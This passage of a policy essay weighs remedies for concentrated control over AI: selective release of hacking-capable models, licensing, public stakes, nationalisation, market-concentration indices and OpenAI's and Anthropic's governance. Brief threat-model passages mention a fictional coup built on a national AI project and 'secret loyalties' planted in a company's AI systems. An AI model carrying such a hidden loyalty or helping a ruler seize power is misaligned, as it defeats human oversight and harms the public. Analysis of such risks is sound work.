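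Biological weapons are harder to defend against because human bodies can't be updated like software. Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous materials, which he thinks is easier than controlling knowledge, and speeding up the approval of new treatments. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and says he would change course if harmful cases began to appear. Waiting for such cases would be reasonable for a model on Meta's own servers, because Meta could restrict it the same day, but it wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone who wanted a copy could already have one.

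### Selective release

Some companies have tried to give defenders a head start by letting them use a dangerous model first. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws without human help, was too dangerous to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing it gave access for defensive work to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic reasoned that securing the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

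Anthropic chose the recipients itself. It favoured organisations that look after important digital infrastructure, but it had no agreed public standard for deciding which infrastructure mattered most or whom to trust with Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested what the model could do, which helped to establish how dangerous it was but not who should have it.

OpenAI did something similar in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the full capabilities and planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical", judged that Astra met it and picked the testers. The AI Security Institute also examined Astra before its release, but again it did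 not assess who should get access.

Selective release handles timing better than publishing everything at once. If Apple repairs a flaw in the iPhone's software before attackers learn about it, more than a billion people benefit without using Mythos. The policy also leaves a private company to decide whose systems to protect first. Amazon and Google were obvious choices for Glasswing because they run much of the world's cloud computing, but they are also major investors in Anthropic. That doesn't make the choice improper, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how much each of these facts mattered.

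A small hospital, or a power company in a country Anthropic hadn't considered, would have no clear way to apply or appeal. A government that needs an American company's permission to defend its own networks has lost some control over its security. Both problems would shrink if a public body set the criteria and heard appeals, even if the company still ran the programme.

Zuckerberg suggests that frontier companies give the US government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers to help repair critical systems. The public would then get the finished models without much delay. Companies would no longer choose who gets to use new models for defense first, but the government would have early use of the most capable AI. In the same essay, Zuckerberg warns about government tyranny and proposes to counter it by giving people powerful agents too, though they would receive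 them later than the government.

### Licences, blocked releases and public stakes

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants governments to take charge of AI. He told The Economist in December 2026 that history would be "stunned" by how much power Amodei, Altman and Musk hold, according to Hindustan Times' *'History will be stunned'*. He said individual companies could no longer restrain the technology, and urged Congress to "get ready, get smart". Business Today reported that he also described a culture of impunity among technology executives.

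Gates had been moving in this direction for months. In August he said there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). GeekWire reported that he proposed new institutions to manage the change, jobs reserved for humans, and a tax on AI and robots. These proposals involved supervision and taxation but did not extend to public ownership.

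He admits he may be a flawed messenger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a federal court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he was in charge. The case is useful evidence about public control because the government restrained a dominant company without owning it. But that restraint had limits, since the judge ordered Microsoft's break-up and an appeals court overturned the order a year later, while upholding much of the finding against the company.

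Licensing is a relatively light form of control. A developer would need permission to build or release models above some level of capability, and could lose it by breaking the conditions. This gives a regulator a reason to inspect every frontier company regularly. But large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than new ones can, so a licence may protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Licensing only a few laboratories, which Bengio warns about, would be a more extreme version of this problem.

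Officials could intervene later but more forcefully if they had the power to block the release of a finished model, as Amodei has proposed. But the company would still have the model, and could use it for its own research while nobody outside had anything comparable. Zuckerberg considers this the most dangerous outcome. A regulator worried about concentrated power would therefore need authority over how a company uses its models internally as well as over what it sells.

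Governments could also own part of the companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes several versions. A government might take small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public compute, defence contracts or help with energy, and put the returns into a separate fund. The fund could pay for retraining and public compute, or pay citizens directly, as Alaska does with a fund built on oil revenue.

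OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, and the government already holds shares in the chipmaker Intel. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further by imposing a one-time 50% tax on certain companies, payable in stock, according to Daily Maverick (2026). A public fund would hold the shares, along with votes and board seats, and pay dividends to citizens.

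The rights attached to a stake matter more than its size. A 5% holding without votes would spread some of the wealth but leave every decision with the existing leaders, while a 50% holding with board seats would change who makes the decisions. The larger holding would also give the government a conflict of interest. Kalash warns that if a state is shareholder, customer and regulator at once, a fine or a blocked release would reduce the value of its own shares. He would put the shares in an independent fund with limited votes and keep the fund's managers away from regulators.

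The idea divides the American right. Trump hinted that he liked it, but David Sacks, his administration's former AI adviser, opposed public stakes and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

### The case for and against nationalisation

Taimur Baig, the chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026) summarises their case in *Who should own AI?* before disagreeing with it. Baig and Annett compare AI with nuclear technology, which states control closely because it can power a city or destroy one. They fear that a handful of companies will turn economic power into political power. They also argue that the public has a claim to the profits, because it paid for decades of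 the underlying research and produced much of the data. In *Kopi Time E178*, a DBS podcast episode, Baig also considers a milder version in which the public sector holds a substantial part of the industry's equity.

Khanna replies that a government can fence off a reactor and inspect a uranium plant, but AI is code and knowledge that has already spread across borders. He also argues that the case for state control is strongest for frontier models, weaker for chips and data centres, and weakest for the thousands of companies that build ordinary applications. Even for frontier models, he expects state-owned laboratories to be safer but slower and less capable.

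His layers improve the proposal more than they refute it. Baig and Annett mostly worry about frontier models, which are the hardest to copy because they need so much compute. Khanna's point about open models is a stronger objection. Even if a government owned every frontier company in the United States, anyone could still download a Chinese open-weight model.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for nationalisation because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He is scathing about Anthropic's proposed rules for blocking a model's release. By his account, regulators would step in only if the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he presents as permission to harm the first 50. That reading is uncharitable, since a threshold for one emergency power doesn't make smaller harms lawful,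 but he is right to ask why a company should propose the number.

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, and Nathan Sanders propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors lose faith in them. They argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security, that public ownership would let both companies return to their mission of developing AI safely in the public interest, "if they are serious about it". Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and staff would earn roughly what civil servants do.

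Public control is an unusually direct test of a company's civilisational mission, because a company that really put humanity before its shareholders should at least be willing to consider it. But its leaders could sincerely refuse because they distrusted the government that would take over. Kalash worries instead that taxpayers would end up rescuing companies that couldn't make a profit.

Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Altman has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Futurism reported his view that nationalisation doesn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". His first remark is a weaker concession because he hasn't proposed a way to make AGI a government project.

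Adam Thierer rejects all these forms of ownership. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls nationalisation "hard" when the government owns the companies outright and "soft" when it takes shares or a cut of the profits, and he thinks both replace competition with political judgement. He argues that people learn which ideas work when many companies can try and fail, and that several of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. Under nationalisation, officials would have to choose which companies and designs to support. Companies would then compete for officials' favour instead of for customers, and the industry would become a regulated monopoly. He prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

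Thierer's warning about favouritism is sound, and it applies to any scheme in which officials hand out contracts or approvals. He is less convincing when he treats a small non-voting stake as a milder form of the same thing, since its owner couldn't choose a design or dismiss an executive. His picture of constant competition also fits applications better than frontier models. Glenn Lockwood, in notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*, asks what an "innovative start-up" could mean when data centres cost billions of dollars. Lockwood was criticising a proposal to regulate AI companies like public utilities, but his question equally challenges the expectation that newcomers will keep the largest companies in check. He also points out that an American AI company, unlike a water or electricity company, can lose its customers to a foreign rival.

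### Whoever holds the government

Nationalisation transfers power over AI to the people who run the government, who already command the armed forces that a company leader would have to win over or defeat to seize power. Forethought's fictional coup begins with a national project of this kind.

Besides ending the race between American companies, a single project would give spies fewer targets and be easier for a legislature to supervise than six organisations. Those benefits depend on the legislature being able to refuse the project money, see its work and dismiss its leaders. Secrecy would make all three difficult, and governments have good reasons to keep such a project secret.

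Elections help, but they may come too late if AI research speeds up sharply, and people abroad have no vote in them. If the United States nationalised its frontier companies, a Singaporean business would still depend on an American supplier, which would then belong to a foreign state.

Forethought's answer is to have several military suppliers and shared access to powerful models. Together, these measures would separate control of AI from control of the government, even where the government pays for the AI. A secret loyalty in one company's systems would not affect the other companies' systems, and legislators or auditors could use models as capable as the president's to examine the executive's actions.

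Having several suppliers is more promising than either a private or a national monopoly, but it depends on the suppliers being independent in practice. Three companies that rent the same data centres, or train their models on one another's outputs, may share a weakness. All of them might also obey the same unlawful order from a president who controlled their contracts. The arrangement therefore also needs legal limits on what any supplier may build. Shared access adds risk too, because each additional person who can use a dangerous model might misuse or leak it.

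The choice between remedies should also depend on how easily each can be reversed. A legislature can repeal a licensing law and a fund can sell its shares, but nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published, and a ruler with the only powerful AI might refuse to give it back. That is a reason to try the lighter forms of public control first, and to publish a model's weights only after outsiders have tested how it could be misused.

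| Remedy | Threat it reduces | Threat it increases | How easily it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Dependence on a supplier that can refuse or withdraw service | Misuse, especially for biological weapons | Impossible once people have copies |
| Free access to a company's models | A gap between people with capable AI and people without it | Dependence on the company that runs the models | Easily, but the company decides |
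| Research commons | The companies' hold on expertise | Leaks of dangerous research, if many people take part | Easily, if funders stop paying |
| Selective release | Attacks before defenders have repaired their systems | A company's power to choose whom it protects | Easily, but the company decides |
| Licensing | Careless development | Protection of established companies from newcomers | By changing the law |
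| Power to block a release | Harm from a dangerous product | Exclusive use of the model inside the company | Officials can lift the block |
| Public stake | Concentrated private wealth | A regulator's reluctance to punish a company the state partly owns | By selling the shares |
| One national project | Competitive pressure and the power of company leaders | Seizure of power by a head of state or the project's director | Very hard if its leaders resist |
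| Several suppliers with shared access | Secret loyalties and control by one person | Leaks and misuse by the larger number of people with access | Fairly easily, including by a ruler who wants to remove the safeguard |

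## Is control over AI narrowing?

These remedies would hardly be worth their risks if competition were already spreading control over AI. Whether it is depends on the layer of the industry, because a company can face strong competition in one layer and hardly any in the next. Factories make chips to other companies' designs. Cloud providers buy the chips and rent them to developers, who train models and sell them to the public, often through a phone, search engine or office program owned by another company.

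### Chips

Control is narrowest in chip manufacturing. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the leading AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The market research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025. That figure understates its position in AI because it includes much simpler chips. TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Neither company builds frontier models or claims to act for humanity. Their position mostly gives leverage to governments, which can forbid them to supply certain customers, as the American and Dutch governments have done with China.

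Nvidia dominates chip design, and Stead and Hobbs cite a figure of 83% for its share of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026. That share may overstate its lead, because Nvidia charges so much for its chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Google spent $12 to $13 billion in 2025 on TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, or about 6% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined computing power of Google's TPUs at that of almost 4 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That was about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

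Computing power can also be measured in more than one way. In a newer Epoch estimate, reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for 50% of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity for running agents. Agents keep long texts in memory, so they depend heavily on how much a chip can store and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. The 73% figure is rough, because when Epoch checked its method against a real model, one Nvidia chip produced only about half the expected output.

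Nvidia's customers are looking for alternatives. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom plans to sell the TPUs it makes with Google to outside customers such as Anthropic. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power because tighter US export controls interrupted Nvidia's sales there.

### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 25%. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the four largest American owners, though that figure excludes smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

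The rise may not continue. In Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives a lower figure of about two-thirds, the writer suspects this will be the peak. Nvidia's accounts offer some support for this, since these five companies provided slightly over half of its data centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, and other customers led the growth. The data also has gaps. Epoch has no full breakdown of the smaller owners, and it assigns some data centres to one company when outside investors own part of them.

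GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, citing an Oxford University report, says American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, about two-thirds of the world's total, and Chinese companies run 39. That gives China close to 30% of the hubs, but it has about 5% of the computing power on Epoch's estimate. A hub can hold a few thousand older chips or several hundred thousand new ones, so computing power is a better guide to who could train a frontier model.

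OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s, out of about 20 million that chipmakers had sold. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, select advertisements or serve other cloud customers.

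The companies with the most ambitious missions therefore mostly rent their AI chips. A supplier could raise its prices or decline to renew a contract, and several suppliers sell competing models. But a large customer also has some bargaining power, especially if it can switch suppliers. Anthropic now also rents from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

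### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They take each company's market share in per cent, square it and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a market with one giant and many small firms scores higher than a market with the same number of equal firms. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market to 1,800, from the 2,500 set in 2010.

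For compute ownership, Google's 25% contributes 625. The other four large owners have 46% between them. If they split it equally, each has 11.5%, and the sum is:

25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

A more uneven split of 20, 12, 10 and 4 raises this to 1,285. Many smaller owners hold the remaining 29%, and if none has more than 5%, they can add at most 5 × 29 = 145. The index for compute ownership is therefore probably between 1,150 and 1,430, well below the American threshold.

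Business spending on language models looks quite different. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spend on access to such models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% would add at most 144. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so some caution about its figures is warranted, but the shares would have to be very wrong for the total to fall below 1,800.

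Those are two of several markets one could measure. Brookings, an American research institute, reports that three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. The index for that market is at least 1,480, the value it would have if the three had equal shares and every other company's share were tiny. One could also treat the five leading frontier developers as a market, using Epoch's estimates of the compute each used at the end of 2025.

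| Market | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by value | Nvidia 83% | At least 6,889 |
| Contract chipmaking, by revenue | TSMC about 70% | At least 4,900 |
| Business spending on language models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| Compute used by five frontier developers | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16%, SpaceXAI 10% | About 2,200 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies, about two-thirds | At least 1,480 |
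| Ownership of AI compute | Google 25%, four others 46% | About 1,150 to 1,430 |

Someone could use a row near the top to argue that AI is dangerously concentrated, or the last row to argue that it isn't. The fourth row depends especially on which developers are counted, because it leaves out every Chinese developer and every smaller developer. It also relies on uncertain estimates from Epoch, in which Google DeepMind could have used anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

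The index also doesn't show when the market leader changes. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had 50% of business spending in 2023 and Anthropic 12%, so the market was highly concentrated at both dates but its leader changed in between. The index treats Google and Anthropic as independent, although Google owns part of Anthropic, and it doesn't measure who controls the votes inside each company. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard that would also track entry, innovation, switching, changes of position and access to strategic inputs. A dashboard would be harder to summarise in a merger case, but it suits an industry where market share figures can be useless after two years.

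### Signs that the lead is still contested

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the top position from OpenAI in November 2025, but OpenAI had regained it by September 2026. Both companies were already at the frontier, so these changes are evidence of rivalry among the leaders but provide little evidence about whether a new company can join them.

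Open-weight models are better evidence on that point, because a newcomer can start from one without paying to train it. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include many of the best open ones, had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. These lags are shorter than the one or two years that Forethought allowed for less wealthy groups, largely because the companies that publish leading open models are not poor. Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in July 2026.

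The lag could lengthen again. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* attributes the success of Chinese open-weight models to efficient algorithms and large-scale distillation of American models. If American companies found a way to prevent distillation, developers that rely on it would have to do more of the work themselves. The published lag also starts from a model's release, so it excludes the months when a developer uses a new model privately.

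AI prices have fallen quickly, which suggests that companies are competing. Epoch calculated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed test score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. A monopolist whose costs fell could also lower its prices, but it would have little reason to pass on so much of the saving. Falling prices do less to restrain a company whose customers need the newest model, because the price of last year's capability doesn't matter to them.

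Customers can switch between models fairly easily, at least while they use them through a third party's platform. Distribution is less open, though a newcomer can still build an audience. OpenAI serves around a billion people without owning a phone operating system or search engine. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun (2026) argues that as models become interchangeable, companies will try to lock users in through agents that know their preferences and have access to their accounts. He adds that Google, Meta and Microsoft already bundle their agents with products people use every day. Von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

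### Rising costs and circular money

Staying at the frontier is getting more expensive, even as last year's models become cheaper to use. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

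OpenAI's computing power has been growing faster than the world's total AI compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's compute increased about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The world's total grew about 3.3-fold a year, or roughly 11-fold over two years, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Together, these estimates imply that OpenAI's share rose by about half. Both estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI started from a small base.

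*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) examines Anthropic's expansion and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. But lenders might not treat a company without Anthropic's revenue or reputation the same way.

Much of the investment in AI developers comes from companies that also sell to them. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. They also rent computing power to it and offer models that compete with Claude. In November 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft's data centres use many Nvidia chips, so some of Nvidia's investment could return to it as sales. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips. Broadcom, which was already making custom chips for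 Google, agreed in October 2025 to develop them with OpenAI too.

This circular financing makes it hard to tell how much demand for AI comes from customers outside the circle. Asianet Newsable reported that Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, said one company was increasingly becoming "the de facto bank of AI". She was concerned, without accusing anyone of fraud, that companies which fund, supply and buy from one another can't easily distinguish success from their own spending, and that leaders may come to believe they are infallible.

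The investments increase concentration in one way and reduce it in another. A supplier that owns part of a developer profits from the developer's success, so it has less reason to compete hard against the developer, and it may learn about the developer's plans. But Anthropic probably could not have challenged OpenAI and Google without this money, and because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are all willing to supply it, no single supplier can easily dictate terms. Competition would be much weaker if the money stopped. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like the one that followed the railway boom could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first. Google and Microsoft could survive several bad years on income from advertising and software, but developers that depend on their investors might not.

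### When scale would produce one winner

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several could. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they described fierce competition among the leading developers but still expected economies of scale and scope to push the market towards concentration.

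The main reason is that developing a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. If F is the cost of development, c the cost of serving one customer and q the number of customers, then:

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and $50 a year to serve to each customer. A company with 100 million customers has an average cost of $100 per customer. A rival with an equally good model and 10 million customers has an average cost of $550. The larger company can make a profit by charging $110, but its rival can't cover its costs at that price.

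Feedback from users can widen the gap, because their questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, which then attracts more users. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a similar financial cycle, in which better models bring in customers whose payments fund the next generation. Marciniak also points out that several competing models may all depend on one cloud provider or chip supplier, so the variety of models on the market can hide a lack of variety among their suppliers.

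These forces favour large companies, but more than one can survive. Several companies can recover their development costs if total spending on AI grows as fast as those costs. Morningstar says that Anthropic made an operating profit in the first two quarters of 2026, although it had considerably less compute than OpenAI. A company can also run short of chips before it has served the whole market, and the customers it turns away then go to its rivals.

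One company could win outright only if development costs kept growing faster than the market, customers insisted on the best model even when a cheaper one would do, the leader's advances were hard to copy, and its customers were hard to win away. The last two conditions do not hold for models today, because open-weight models follow closely behind and businesses can easily change supplier. However, agents could make switching harder, and if automated research sped up greatly, even a three-month lag could be decisive.

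In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) builds four scenarios from two of these uncertainties: whether entry stays expensive and whether models become interchangeable. If entry is cheap and models are alike, AI ends up like generic medicine, with many suppliers and low profits. If entry is expensive and models are alike, it ends up more like the oil industry, where a few enormous companies sell much the same thing. Cheap entry and distinct models would produce specialists in different fields. The large technology companies dominate outright only if entry is expensive and the best models stay clearly ahead. Present evidence fits the oil scenario best, at least for general-purpose models, which would still leave the market to a few companies. The economist Jason Furman thinks that being first will probably matter only in some areas (Sweet, 2026, *Who’ll win AI race?*).

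### Barr's speech and the Delphi study

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, discussed the same forces at Yale University on 12 November 2026, in his *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*. He said that AI depends on data, computing power and constant improvement, which all favour large companies, and that the leaders' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. If a few AI companies took most of the returns, he argued, their owners and managers would become much richer. Large businesses could afford the best systems and would take customers from smaller ones.

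Barr said that "vigorous competition" had so far kept access to AI fairly broad, and that smaller businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models, The Tribune reported in *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*. With enough competition, AI might become as cheap and widespread as the internet.

Barr's most striking figure is labour's share of US national income, which stayed between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War but fell to 52.8%, the lowest on record, by the second quarter of 2026. The decline began in 2001, and Barr accepted that part of it reflects how statisticians measure income. The figure shows that workers had already lost ground to owners of capital before AI replaced many of them, but not that AI companies gained what workers lost.

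The widest survey of expert opinion on the danger is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from negligible to catastrophic over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

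The experts placed power centralisation among the five most severe risks. They estimated that it had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the danger. Competition between developers was also in the top five, but with such steps their estimate fell below 10%. The panel apparently thought it was easier to make competition safer than to stop power from concentrating.

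Saeri and colleagues note that the percentages are averages of personal beliefs, and that a small change in the wording of the scale could have moved a risk across the 10% line. They also acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Because the scale groups different kinds of harm together, an expert thinking of a $100 billion loss and one thinking of a dictatorship could have given the same answer. The study did not ask whether control is narrowing, so it is evidence of the experts' concern rather than of changes in the market.

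### Narrow layers and contested ones

Control over chip manufacture is concentrated and will probably stay so for years, because a rival would need factories, machines and experience that even a rich company couldn't acquire quickly. Control over chip design is concentrated too, although Google has shown that a rich enough customer can design its own chips. Five companies came to own a larger share of compute in 2024 and 2025, but they compete with one another, and the trend may have stopped.

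A few companies compete to build frontier models. The lead passes between them and cheaper models follow within months, so the evidence doesn't show that any one developer is pulling ahead permanently. There is stronger evidence that the group is closing to newcomers, since a company that wanted to join now would need tens of billions of dollars a year and would have to rent its compute from a competitor. Control over distribution is the least settled. ChatGPT reached a billion people without an established platform behind it, but AI agents could give the owners of established platforms their advantage back.

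## Do company charters, trusts and pledges restrain their leaders?

Where competitors do little to restrain a frontier company, its own rules might do more. Whether they do depends on who can remove the chief executive, who can change the mission, and who can go to court if the leaders ignore it. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, so a leader who gave up too much profit for humanity's sake could lose the job.

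OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by giving other people power over the board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes these people as self-appointed, because neither the investors nor the public choose them. Investors supply billions of dollars, but these people decide, directly or indirectly, how much profit to sacrifice for the mission.

According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), only three companies have ever given guardians power to override investors. The first was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several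 American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to the brand in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can defeat their own purpose. They studied an ice cream company, which is weak evidence about AI companies, but OpenAI's directors had a similar experience.

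### OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman

Until 2025 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits. In November 2023 they dismissed Altman, who had helped design this arrangement, saying he had lost their confidence. Safety concerns were reportedly one reason. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*, and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

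Microsoft and other investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was chief executive again five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had voted against him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Prominent safety researchers later left the company.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman and did so, but couldn't make the decision last. Most of the company's value depended on staff who could work elsewhere, and many of them held shares in it when it was worth more than $80 billion. They may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry with directors who explained very little. The board might have succeeded if it had published its reasons and found a successor the staff trusted. The episode is therefore good evidence that legal authority isn't enough, but weaker evidence that no board could remove a popular chief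 executive.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because these officials supervise charities and could have sued to stop the change.

Under the conditions attached to OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions, including by halting a model's release. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's control comes more from these rights than from its shares, since it held only 26% of the company after the restructuring.

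Fried doubts that this restrains OpenAI's leaders much. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and that nearly every director of the Foundation, which is supposed to supervise the company, also sits on the board of the business. Fried doesn't expect these directors to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks a governance structure has to work for decades and under less agreeable successors. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general for looser terms if its structure made it harder to sell shares to the public.

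The attorneys general of California and Delaware are probably the strongest outside force holding OpenAI to its mission. They are elected, and they can act without owning shares. But they would have to notice a breach and be willing to fight one of the country's most valuable companies over it. They also represent only their own states, while OpenAI's mission concerns everyone.

### Musk's lawsuit

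Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, sued over its mission in 2024, before any attorney general did. He had given it $38 million in its early years. He alleged that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, CNN).

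On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it immediately. California allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury decided that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021.

The jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken their duty to the original mission, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains. Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had settled a question of fact, not of law.

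The testimony gave some support to both sides. Brockman acknowledged that he had agreed with OpenAI's founding promise to benefit humanity without needing to generate financial returns, and that his stake might now be worth $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. But CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had created a great deal of value for the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself and left when he failed to gain control of it.

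The verdict shows how hard it is for a private person to enforce OpenAI's promises. Musk could sue only because he had donated money, and despite his nearly unlimited funds, he lost because he had waited too long. Most people whom OpenAI says it serves have given it nothing and would have no such claim. Because Musk lost on timing, the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promises.

### How votes work at Anthropic

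Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's structure from working there. According to TIME, Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter. After Altman's dismissal, investors asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and the company's general counsel told them it could not.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The prospectus divides them into five classes:

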